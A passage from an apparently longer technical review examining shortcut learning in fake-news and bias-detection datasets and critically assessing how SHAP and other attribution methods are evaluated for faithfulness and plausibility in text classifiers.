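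Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, measured how often a claim's text alone is not enough to assess it. Eight experts judged claims from 29 datasets, and all of them concluded that at least half were impossible to assess without a web search. Even a search would not help with some claims, such as "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator is meant.

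### An agency name that gives the answer away

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the labels in a dataset but isn't what the labels describe. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) describes the clearest documented case, which is in ISOT, a popular collection of fake and genuine news articles. All 21,417 genuine articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Reuters articles usually open with a place name and the agency's name in brackets, and Verma found "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. By those figures, a program that only checked for this word would label 99.6% of the collection correctly.

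Deleting the agency name hardly makes the task harder. When Verma removed it along with thousands of duplicate articles, the F1 score of a simple linear classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. The classifier still reached 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights. The strongest signs of a genuine article included "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" pointed to a fake one. These terms reflect newswire style and some websites' use of stock photographs, and are little evidence of whether an article is accurate.

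The scores dropped when the test articles covered new subjects. DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.999 on a random sample of ISOT articles, but when Verma trained it on some subjects and tested it on others, its F1 was 0.26. Judging from the published figures, it labelled about 77% of the genuine articles as fake. Much of the drop came from a badly placed threshold, since the best possible one would have given 0.80. But the linear classifier did better on the new subjects (0.81, or 0.89 with the best threshold), so DistilBERT, the stronger model, had apparently come to depend more on the shortcut. Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the same DistilBERT model scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the subjects it had trained on.

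Verma also tested the ISOT classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. None did better than labeling every statement "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure. More basically, no publisher in ISOT has both true and false articles. A classifier could therefore fit the data equally well by learning to recognize truth or Reuters' house style, and the style is much easier to learn.

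Other datasets also contain shortcuts. Thibault and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset and found that it did suspiciously well on twelve of them. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, except for some about Trump. Tweets with "pfizer" or "michigan" are consistently labelled false, and those with "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true. In two older Twitter datasets, the first three digits of a tweet's ID number, which encode its posting time, were enough to predict the label well. LIAR passed the keyword check, but experts judged that more than a quarter of its claims may be impossible to verify even with a search. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) examines broader possible shortcuts, including a text's sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts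 the text).

### What SHAP highlighted

Most SHAP studies of fake news train a classifier, explain a few predictions and comment on the words, rather than starting from shortcuts. In *Explainable Fake News Detection Based on BERT and SHAP Applied to COVID-19*, Men and Mariano (2024) trained a BiLSTM, a small network that reads a text word by word in both directions, to imitate larger models of the BERT family. In *Deteksi Berita Hoaks Berbahasa Indonesia yang Dapat Dijelaskan Menggunakan IndoBERT dan SHAP*, Hasnan, Bakti and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an encoder pre-trained on Indonesian. In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) used an encoder pre-trained on tweets about COVID-19. In the master's thesis *SHAP in Fake News Detection*, Guettl (2023) explained one BERT classifier for LIAR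 and another for news titles from a Kaggle competition.

| Study | Data | Classifier's score | Texts explained | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and Mariano | 10,202 COVID-19 items | Up to 93.2% accuracy | 4 | "report", "daily", "public" (genuine); "poor", "vulnerable" (fake) |
| González Silot and colleagues | 10,700 COVID-19 tweets | Macro F1 of 98.4 | Whole dataset | "$", "URL", "cdc", "southern" |
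| Hasnan and colleagues | 4,980 Indonesian texts | 87% accuracy | 2 | "menko", "kontroversi"; "guru", "madrasah" |
| Guettl, LIAR | Political statements | 56% accuracy | 1,000 | "delaying", "operation", "attorneys" |
| Guettl, Kaggle | News titles | 98% accuracy | 1,000 | "pole", "ising", "minor" |

Unlike the sentiment charts, the charts for news classifiers have almost nothing in common with each other. "Excellent" means roughly the same in any set of reviews, but no set of words marks false news in general, so each classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its own data.

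Men and Mariano give a reasonable explanation for the words SHAP picks out, which is that official sources write "report" and "daily", while people who spread false stories use negative emotion. But the claim about negative emotion depends on two fake texts, and health agencies also write about the poor and the vulnerable. In Men and Mariano's test, deleting the words SHAP picks out lowered the classifier's accuracy more than deleting random words did. This is evidence that the classifier uses those words, but not that "vulnerable" is a sign of a false claim.

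The same applies to other COVID-19 examples. In *A New cross-domain strategy based XAI models for fake news detection* (2023), SHAP highlighted "Chinese", "authorities", "confirm" and "bat", and most of the words in a text with "experts say" counted towards "real", although a false claim can also include that phrase. In Ayoub and colleagues' *Combat COVID-19 Infodemic Using Explainable Natural Language Processing Models* (2021), "help" was among the top words for both a true claim and a false one.

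The Indonesian chart is hard to interpret. Hasnan and colleagues explained the first text of each class, cut it to 25 words and limited SHAP to 100 runs of the classifier. With so few runs for a text of that length, many words probably received a share of their group's score rather than a separate score. "Menko" is short for a coordinating minister, "guru" means teacher, and a madrasah is an Islamic school, so the words mostly reflect the topics of the two texts. The researchers conclude that IndoBERT captures relations between words and not just their frequency, but a list of single words cannot show that.

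Even the direction of the scores is uncertain. The paper describes blue as support for a prediction and pink as evidence against it, the reverse of SHAP's convention. Its text lists 723 valid articles and 273 hoaxes in the test set, but its results tables reverse these numbers. If the text is right, the classifier's recall of 0.95 is for valid news, and it caught only 64% of the hoaxes. Either way, labelling every article with the larger class would have been 73% accurate.

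*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) examines where SHAP scores fall in an article rather than which words get them. For a CNN, the highlighted words formed compact patches, which the study plausibly attributes to the network's short filters. However, SHAP's Partition explainer also produces patches when it reaches its limit on model evaluations before scoring the words of a long article separately. Comparing the patches with those for another network helps only if both explanations used the same settings and enough evaluations to score words separately.

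### Removing the suspicious words

González Silot and colleagues went further than the others by acting on what SHAP showed. Their preprocessing had replaced every web link with the string "$URL$", and SHAP gave high scores to "$" and "URL". The true texts in their dataset, Constraint, were tweets, while the false claims came from Twitter, Facebook, WhatsApp and fact-checking sites, so a link could easily have signalled the source. They deleted links, hashtags, emoticons and user names and retrained the classifier. SHAP then highlighted "Rwanda", "Tanzania", "Netflix" and "Nicaragua", so they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with category labels and retrained again.

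To see whether this helped, they trained classifiers on each of three COVID-19 datasets and tested them on all three. Each cell gives the F1 score before and after the changes.

| Trained on | Tested on Constraint | Tested on CTF | Tested on COVID-19 Fake News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 98.5 → 97.0 | 31.5 → 54.0 | 55.0 → 59.0 |
| CTF | 26.1 → 66.3 | 96.5 → 96.5 | 31.0 → 41.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | 25.4 → 66.7 | 54.2 → 52.9 | 99.1 → 90.3 |

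Scores on unfamiliar datasets rose in five of six cases, from an average of 37 to 57. This is the best evidence among these studies that SHAP can lead researchers to a real problem. But the experiment removed many cues together, so it cannot show that "$" or "Rwanda" in particular had lowered the scores. An average of 57 is also not much better than guessing on a two-class task, so most of what the classifiers had learned still applied only to their own dataset.

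Two of the original classifiers had macro F1 scores of 25 and 26 on Constraint, the lowest starting scores, although giving every tweet the same label would score at least 32. Either the cues they had learned were associated with the opposite label in Constraint, or the datasets' labels did not match. The paper's text and one of its tables give different counts of true and fake tweets in Constraint, so the labels may have been mixed up, and the two largest gains may be unreliable.

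### Guettl's tests of SHAP

Guettl tested how well SHAP explains fake-news classifiers, using 1,000 texts each from LIAR, the Kaggle titles and, for comparison, IMDb film reviews. The thesis concludes that SHAP's explanations of the fake-news classifiers are correct, meaning faithful to the model; output-complete, meaning that they cover enough of the model's behaviour to account for the output; and continuous, meaning that similar texts get similar explanations.

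One test of correctness compared explanation scores for the trained BERT with scores for the same texts from a copy with random parameters. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was close to zero for both fake-news datasets. This rules out a method that ignores the model, but the test is weak because random scores would also pass it.

In the other, more demanding correctness test, Guettl ranked all the tokens in a dataset by their average SHAP value, hid the top 20% wherever they occurred, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For the Kaggle titles it fell by 0.41, compared with 0.17 for random tokens. For LIAR it fell by 0.16, less than the 0.24 for random tokens. Guettl attributes the LIAR result to the classifier's low accuracy, but an explanation can be faithful to an inaccurate classifier, so low accuracy alone does not explain the failure.

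To test output completeness, Guettl hid the ten highest-scoring tokens in each text, or kept those ten and hid the rest. For IMDb reviews, which are much longer, Guettl used 100 tokens instead of ten.

| Accuracy | LIAR | Kaggle titles | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 56% | 98% | 88% |
| Top tokens hidden | 51.4% | 51.2% | 57.9% |
| Random tokens hidden | 53.7% | 53.2% | 68.2% |
| Only top tokens kept | 54.8% | 59.9% | 83.5% |
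| Only random tokens kept | 55.2% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

SHAP does well on the film reviews, where keeping 100 of about 290 tokens preserves most of the accuracy. On the fake-news data, it beats random choice by about two points, a gap that chance can easily produce with 1,000 texts, and in one comparison it has no advantage. The Kaggle titles average only 19 tokens, so the ten that SHAP ranked highest make up more than half of each title, yet keeping only those ten cut accuracy from 98% to 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the explanations are complete. The inputs may be part of the reason, since Guettl filled the gaps with padding tokens and BERT may handle such texts badly.

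The continuity test replaced about 10% of the words and divided the change in the SHAP values by the distance between the original and altered texts. A large result means a small edit changed the explanation a lot. The maximum was 4.8 for one fake-news dataset and 0.72 for the other, but the thesis is inconsistent about which dataset had which value. Guettl calls these values promising because other researchers found maximums of 21 and 32 for a different transformer. However, those researchers also used other explanation methods and a stricter limit on how far an altered text could be from the original. Guettl had to triple that limit to get any usable texts.

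Small SHAP values also make this measure look good. Guettl prints the full scores for the title "20 wines for under $20: the fall edition - the new york times", labeled "reliable". The base value is 10.309 and the output is 10.381, so the words together changed the output by only 0.07. The largest token score is 0.013. If many titles have scores this small, the scores can't change much.

The wine title also contains the words "new york times", which look like a shortcut. Of the five random rows Guettl shows from the Kaggle data, the two reliable titles end in "the new york times" and the three unreliable ones do not. In the wine title, "new", "york" and "times" get −0.0015, −0.0013 and −0.0033, among the smallest scores in the text. These small scores do not rule out a shortcut, because the classifier gave nearly the same output with every word hidden. That left SHAP almost nothing to divide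 among the words, so no word could have received a large score unless others cancelled it.

### Two detectors of biased sentences

Wording is more relevant to detecting biased news than to detecting fake news, because a sentence can be both biased and true. "The senator finally admitted that taxes rose" may be accurate, but "finally admitted" is slanted against the senator. A classifier that relies on loaded words is therefore using evidence more closely related to the label than one that relies on the word "Reuters".

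Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, compared two such classifiers from the RoBERTa family, bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT, on BABE, a dataset of news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or not. DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT had additional pre-training on text from the domain. For each classifier, Ghosh explained the probability of "biased" for up to 100 sentences of each of three kinds: biased sentences that it flagged, neutral sentences that it wrongly flagged (false positives), and neutral sentences that it did not flag. Bias-detector had only 37 false positives and DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT had 12, so the totals were 237 and 212 sentences.

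The highest-ranked words for bias-detector included "boasted", "bloated", "dubious", "antisemitic" and "skeptics". For DA-RoBERTa they included "heartlessness", "flippantly", "lashed", "antisemitic" and "dubious". Most of these are judgemental, as one would hope. But the ranking uses the mean absolute score per occurrence, so a rare word can rank highly, and "heartlessness" is unlikely to have occurred more than once or twice in 212 sentences. The differences between the two lists may reflect which sentences Ghosh sampled as much as any difference between the classifiers.

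Ghosh's main finding is that, for bias-detector, words had larger absolute SHAP values on average in false positives (0.035) than in correctly flagged sentences. For DA-RoBERTa, the average was smaller in false positives (0.022) than in correctly flagged sentences. Ghosh concludes that bias-detector has stronger internal evidence when it is wrong, which would be worrying for a newsroom that took strong highlighting as a sign of reliability.

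Conflicting evidence within a sentence can also raise the mean absolute SHAP score. Suppose a classifier raises the probability of bias from a base value of 0.40 to 0.80 for two ten-word sentences. In the first, every score is positive and the total is +0.40, so the mean absolute score is 0.04. In the second, some words add 0.60 and others subtract 0.20, so the mean is 0.08, although the classifier is equally confident about both. Bias-detector's false positives fit this pattern, since "said" (0.13), "tuesday" (0.11) and "could" (0.11) were among their top words and all pushed the prediction away from bias. Sentence length also matters, because the same total divided among fewer words gives a higher average.

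In the false positives, many top words have SHAP scores that count against bias, yet the classifier predicts bias with an average probability of 0.80. Ghosh finds this puzzling and suggests that word-level SHAP misses interactions or context. The scores do include these effects in total, because efficiency makes them sum to the whole change from the base value. Either the positive words must have outweighed the negative ones, or the base value was already high.

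The word "illegal" shows more directly why a highlighted word is not enough to judge whether a prediction is right. In bias-detector, it pushed predictions towards "biased" both in correctly flagged sentences, with an average score of +0.35, and in false positives, with an average of +0.14. The classifier might react to "illegals are flooding in" and, less strongly, to "the court found the contract illegal". In DA-RoBERTa, "claims" similarly scored 0.21 in false positives, while "claimed" and "claiming" appeared in correctly flagged sentences. DA-RoBERTa had only 12 false positives, so the figure for "claims" may come from a single sentence.

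Ghosh also sorted each classifier's top 100 words by type. DA-RoBERTa's false positives had more function words, such as "the" and "of", and more words about time than its correct predictions. Ghosh takes this as a sign that the errors come from ambiguous discourse, but sample size could produce the same result. Twelve sentences may contain only two or three hundred different words, so their top 100 will include words like "the" and "of", while a hundred sentences contain far more loaded words to fill the list.

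### Recounting the errors

Ghosh reports false positive rates of 15.6% for bias-detector and 5.7% for DA-RoBERTa. These are the shares of explained sentences that were false positives (37/237 and 12/212). A false positive rate is normally the share of neutral sentences that a classifier flags, but Ghosh's sampling left out most of the neutral sentences. The published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the counts for the full test set of about 1,000 sentences.

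| | bias-detector | DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sentences caught | 448 | 394 |
| Biased sentences missed | 111 | 165 |
| Neutral sentences flagged | 37 | 12 |
| Neutral sentences left alone | 404 | 429 |
| False positive rate | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| All errors | 148 | 177 |

The real rates are about half of those reported. The claim that DA-RoBERTa makes 63% fewer false positives than bias-detector comes from the reported rates, while the counts give 68%. But DA-RoBERTa also misses 54 more biased sentences. It flags fewer sentences overall, both biased and unbiased, and raising bias-detector's threshold might have had a similar effect without any difference in how the two classifiers process a sentence.

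Ghosh supports the difference in false positives with McNemar's test, which compares the sentences that only one of the two classifiers gets right. The reported result is significant (p = 0.017), but the test covered all errors, not just false positives. Its published value implies that bias-detector alone was right on 83 sentences and DA-RoBERTa alone on 54, so the result favours bias-detector, the classifier that Ghosh criticises for over-flagging.

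The SHAP analysis did not include any biased sentences that the classifiers had missed. These misses make up 75% of bias-detector's errors and 93% of DA-RoBERTa's, so the analysis does not explain most of their mistakes.

### From a highlighted word to a tested shortcut

*UNMASK* (2026) separates two questions: whether an attribute is unusually common under one label in the training data, and whether the trained model uses it. A model may rely on only some of the patterns available to it. Counting words answers the first question, while a SHAP chart can suggest an answer to the second, which still needs to be tested because SHAP scores are averages over masked texts.

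A simple test for the Kaggle titles would be to count how often "the new york times" appears under each label, delete it from reliable titles, add it to unreliable ones and run the classifier on the edited titles. If the predicted labels changed, the classifier would depend on the newspaper's name, whatever score SHAP had given it. Retraining without the name and testing on titles from other newspapers would then show whether the classifier could learn anything more useful.

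SHAP is most helpful for finding shortcuts that consist of a few odd tokens, such as "$" and "URL". It is less suited to a shortcut like the one that remained in ISOT after Verma's cleaning, where thousands of ordinary words each contributed a little. No single word in a SHAP chart of that shortcut would look suspicious, and a researcher might well assume that "said" was harmless.

None of these tests can show whether a claim is false. For a text beginning "Bananas can prevent", *A New cross-domain strategy based XAI models for fake news detection* reports an output of 0.845 in favour of "fake", with most of the words in red. The classifier was right, but the evidence that bananas do not prevent COVID-19 is in medical research, and SHAP only divides credit for the output among the words of the claim. If the classifier had called the claim genuine, SHAP would still have produced a complete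 chart with scores that added up exactly.

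## Tests of whether highlighted words drive the prediction

SHAP scores always add up to the change in the classifier's output, but the largest scores do not necessarily fall on the words that mattered most. There is no ground-truth attribution to check the scores against, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They test faithfulness by changing the text and measuring how the output responds, and plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with words that people marked as evidence.

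Tests of faithfulness to the classifier and tests of agreement with human readers can give opposite results. Suppose a classifier labels a news story genuine only because it contains "(Reuters)", the shortcut that Verma found in ISOT. A chart that highlights only this word is faithful, but it probably wouldn't match the choices of a careful reader, who might mark quotations from named officials instead. A chart that highlights those quotations would match the reader's choices but be wrong about the classifier.

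El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, found such a split in practice. They explained eight sentiment classifiers with SHAP, LIME and anchors, a method that looks for a few words whose presence is enough to determine the prediction. To test faithfulness, they measured each classifier's accuracy when it was given only the words a method had selected. To test plausibility, they compared those words with the words ten data scientists had marked in 1,973 film-review sentences. The table gives the accuracy for three of the classifiers.

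| Classifier | Full text | LIME's words | SHAP's words | Anchors' words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.9% | 92.6% | 87.6% | 67.3% |
| RoBERTa | 90.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 82.3% |
| CNN | 71.4% | 88.4% | 69.1% | 55.4% |

Anchors ranked last for most of the eight classifiers, but the words it highlighted agreed best with the ones people had marked. However, the annotators did not agree much with each other. They had no marked word in common in 934 of the sentences, so there was often no single human explanation to compare against.

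LIME's lead in the table is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. A faithful explanation should reproduce the classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones. If the CNN is right about 71% of full texts and 88% of LIME's extracts from the same texts, its prediction must have changed for at least 17% of them. But the two figures may not describe the same texts, since the paper presents the full-text accuracies as results on IMDb and takes the explained sentences from Rotten Tomatoes.

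### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most later studies compare the classifier with itself instead. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard measures in 2020. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, and let *R* be the set of words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_{R})$$

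where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the words in *R* and $x_R$ is the text with only those words. Suppose the output is 0.92 for the full text, 0.40 without the top two words and 0.85 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Here the classifier loses most of its confidence without the two words and needs little else.

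Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree when a text contains redundant words. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", either word alone is enough for an output of 0.90, and the explanation ranks "superb" first. Deleting "superb" leaves the output at 0.90, and so does deleting every other word. Both scores are therefore 0, which is the worst typical result for comprehensiveness but an excellent one for sufficiency.

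Papers also use the same names for different calculations. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop by the original probability, which turns the 0.52 above into 0.57. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, and averages three runs because LIME and Kernel SHAP both sample randomly. For emotion explanations, Siddiqui used "sufficiency" to mean the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the explanations.

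A score on either measure depends on the classifier as well as the explanation method. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, fine-tuned LegalBERT, an encoder for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They trained a second version with a penalty intended to reduce stereotypes. It classified cases equally well, but its SHAP explanations had worse sufficiency in all five training runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

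SHAP may have described the second version less accurately, or that version may spread its evidence over more words, and sufficiency does not show which. If the evidence is spread out, no short list of words would suffice, however well SHAP ranked them.

### SHAP against other methods

*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) compares SHAP with attention weights from the last layer. Its SHAP scores come from the SHAP library's general text explainer, which normally selects the Partition explainer. For 200 texts from each of two datasets, Firmawan and Darnoto replaced the highest-ranked tokens with mask tokens and measured the average change in the classifier's confidence. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, when five tokens are masked.

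| Classifier | IMDb, SHAP | IMDb, attention | Hate speech, SHAP | Hate speech, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP also outperformed attention in every comparison when one or three tokens were masked. But attention is a weak baseline, because its weights have no sign and are not tied to a class. The study also reports no results for masking random tokens, so it is unclear how much masking any five tokens would have changed the output. This matters most for the hate-speech tweets, which average 21 tokens, because five masks cover about a quarter of the text.

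Firmawan and Darnoto conclude that explanations are most faithful for DeBERTa, the most accurate classifier. But if a classifier reacts more strongly to masking, its predictions will change more even if the words are ranked no better. DeBERTa's predictions also change the most when words are ranked by attention, which fits this simpler explanation.

The hate-speech results have further problems, so the IMDb results are safer evidence. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, so a program that never predicted it would be 94.2% accurate, which is better than all four classifiers. DeBERTa's accuracy of 91.3% is also incompatible with its reported F1 of 89.8, if that is the macro F1 the paper describes. With so few positive examples, macro F1 could reach only about 76 at that accuracy.

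Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared six methods on five encoders, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, using IMDb and a set of tweets. They describe SHAP as a perturbation method that works with any model, a description that fits both Kernel SHAP and the Partition explainer. Three of the other methods need access to the network: Input×Gradient multiplies gradients by the input vectors, Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight a layer's activations, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the layers. The table shows the results for DeBERTa-xlarge on IMDb.

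| Method | Agreement with people | Change after editing the text (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrast between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.214 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| LRP | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.31 | 0.301 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.037 | −0.97 | 0.36 |
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Mersha and colleagues found that LIME agreed best with people in nine of the ten combinations of encoder and dataset. The exception was BERT-base on tweets, where SHAP scored 0.57 to LIME's 0.47 and LRP scored slightly higher than SHAP. They conclude that LIME performs best overall, but they did not measure how the classifier's output changes when the highlighted words change. Agreement with people measures plausibility, which three machine-learning experts judged on 100 texts from each dataset.

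The other columns depend heavily on how the measures work. The change after editing is the average difference in raw scores, so dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make it look ten times as stable. Attention weights are tiny because they add up to 1 over the whole text. In a 200-token review, the average weight is 0.005, so a change of 0.007 would be larger than the average weight.

Consistency measures whether two retrained copies of a classifier that differ in their attention weights also differ in their explanations. When the explanation consists of attention weights, this compares attention with itself, so the result is close to 1 by construction. The measure of contrast between classes uses a formula for comparing probability distributions. SHAP values can be negative and do not add up to 1, so the result depends on how they are converted into probabilities.

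*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight explanation methods for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on film reviews in which people had marked phrases as evidence. SHAP's Partition explainer matched the marked phrases best, which made it the most plausible method. In Mersha and colleagues' comparison the most plausible method was LIME, and in El Zini and colleagues' it was anchors. DeepLIFT, which traces how the network's activations differ from those for a neutral input, had the best overall faithfulness scores in *EvalxNLP*. These scores came from "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which don't remove whole tokens but randomly blank out part of each token's vector, with the amount depending on the token's score.

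### Why the rankings disagree

Different classifiers, SHAP variants and numbers of masked texts account for some of the disagreement. But two measures can rank explanations differently even when everything else is the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a small model that has four inputs and outputs 1 when all are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The paper compares three explanations of this output, here called A, B and C.

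| Explanation | Its top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Infidelity is the average squared gap between an input's score and the effect of removing that input. Explanation A scores each input by the effect of removing it, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two inputs produce an output of only 0.05 by themselves, which gives it the worst sufficiency. Each explanation is best on one measure, and none of the measures contains a mistake.

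Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation means. Highlighting a word could mean that the word is necessary for the prediction, that it is sufficient, or that removing it would change the output by the amount shown. They sort eight published measures by which of these meanings each one tests.

One of their examples, about a rejected loan application, also applies to text. Suppose a two-word idiom raises the log-odds of "positive" by 4, but only when both words are present, and two ordinary words independently raise it by 3 and 2.5, for a total of 9.5. SHAP assigns 2 to each word of the idiom, so it ranks the two ordinary words highest.

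| Two words chosen | Log-odds lost without them | Log-odds lost with only them |
|---|---|---|
| The two ordinary words (SHAP's choice) | 5.5 | 4 |
| Both words of the idiom | 4 | 5.5 |
| One idiom word and the stronger ordinary word | 7 | 6.5 |

SHAP's choice has the best sufficiency of any pair. A pair that included one word of the idiom would have better comprehensiveness, because removing that word destroys the whole idiom. Comprehensiveness is therefore the better test for finding a small edit that would change a prediction, and SHAP's top words may not be the best ones to edit. Sufficiency is the better test for choosing a short extract to stand in for the text.

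### The circularity objection

A more basic weakness of deletion tests is that they hide words in much the same way as SHAP does. Firmawan and Darnoto, for example, tested SHAP's scores with the same kind of mask token used to compute them. This gave SHAP an advantage over attention weights, which are computed only from the complete text. LIME has a similar advantage because it is also fitted to texts with missing words.

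Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that selects the reasons for a loan rejection by their Shapley values. They proved that it always selects the reasons that score highest on one particular removal test. The test replaces groups of factors with those of an approved applicant, weights the groups as Kernel SHAP does, and measures how closely the change in output follows the share of the named reasons that were replaced. The procedure would therefore always do best on this test, even if the altered applications made no sense.

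The usual tests on text weight the masked versions differently from SHAP, and the idiom example shows that SHAP can do poorly on them, so the way SHAP is calculated only partly guarantees that it will agree with them. But SHAP and a test can still make the same error when a classifier responds to the masks themselves. Suppose a classifier ignores the word "the" but lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.05 for every mask token it reads. Hiding "the" always lowers the probability by 0.05, so SHAP gives the word a score of +0.05. A deletion test that hides "the" finds the same drop and appears to confirm the score, even though replacing "the" with "this" would not change the prediction.

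Guettl's comparison with random tokens deals with part of this problem, because subtracting the random-token result removes any effect that all masks share. The comparison does not help when masks do more damage in some places than in others. Hiding a verb, for example, may disturb the classifier more than hiding an article, even if neither word is evidence for the label.

### Ways around it

Retraining the model with the highlighted words removed solves the problem of unfamiliar text, because the gaps are then part of its training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this approach for images in 2019. Their method removes the highest-ranked features from all the training examples, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy drops.

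However, the retrained model is not the one that SHAP explained, and it can learn to use other evidence. Verma's linear classifier did almost as well on ISOT without "(Reuters)". A retraining test would therefore make the agency name look almost irrelevant, even if the original classifier had relied on nothing else. The retrained model can also learn the label from which words are missing if the explanation method removes different kinds of words from positive and negative reviews.

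Another option, described in *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024), is to fill the gaps with words predicted by a language model such as BERT. The method replaces at most 20% of the tokens, because BERT needs most of a text to guess the rest. This limit rules out most sufficiency tests, which remove the majority of the words. A replacement can also be too similar to the original word. If the language model replaces "great" with "excellent", the classifier's output will hardly change, although "great" may have determined the original prediction.

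Researchers can also plant a shortcut, so that they know what the explanation should highlight. They add an artificial word to the training texts of one class, train the classifier and check that adding or removing the word flips its predictions. A faithful explanation should then rank this word first. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues published such a protocol in 2021. This kind of test comes closest to supplying a correct answer, but mainly for the easiest case, a single decisive word. A method that finds that word may still fail on an idiom, or on a house style like Reuters', which is spread over many words.

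### Texts assembled from known parts

Mariotti and colleagues' own test leaves the sentences intact. They join two or four texts from a dataset, half from one class and half from others, and use each method to explain the first class. They include only texts that the classifier labels correctly when each is shown alone. In a mixture of two favourable and two unfavourable reviews, a method should find evidence for "positive" in the favourable reviews and evidence against it in the unfavourable ones.

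The TextFocus score is calculated by dividing each sentence's attribution scores by its length, then finding the share of the total absolute attribution that has the correct sign, which is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. Suppose the favourable reviews have 0.5 of positive attribution and 0.1 of negative, and the unfavourable ones have 0.1 of positive and 0.3 of negative. The correct part is 0.5 + 0.3 out of a total of 1.0, so the score is 0.80. Random attributions would score about 0.5.

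They tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDb and a six-emotion dataset.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradient SHAP | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

Two simpler gradient methods also scored about 0.5. The bad result is for Gradient SHAP, which is not the version of SHAP that most text studies use. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a neutral baseline and the text, without hiding any words. The test did not include Kernel SHAP or the Partition explainer. LIME's good score suggests that methods that hide words can pass the test, but this is only indirect evidence for SHAP.

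Gradient SHAP's failure is still relevant because its scores summed to the change in the classifier's output. Mariotti and colleagues increased the number of samples until the two matched to within 1%, yet the scores were about as likely to fall on the wrong sentences as on the right ones. DeepLIFT also performed at chance level, although it ranked first for faithfulness in Dhaini and colleagues' comparison.

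TextFocus checks only whether a method picks the right sentence. A method that highlighted "film" instead of "delightful" in a favourable review would score just as well. A list of sentiment words would also score well on film reviews, even though it doesn't depend on the classifier. To check for this, Mariotti and colleagues repeated the test on SST-2 with a classifier whose parameters were random. A fixed word list would have kept its high score, but the average score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

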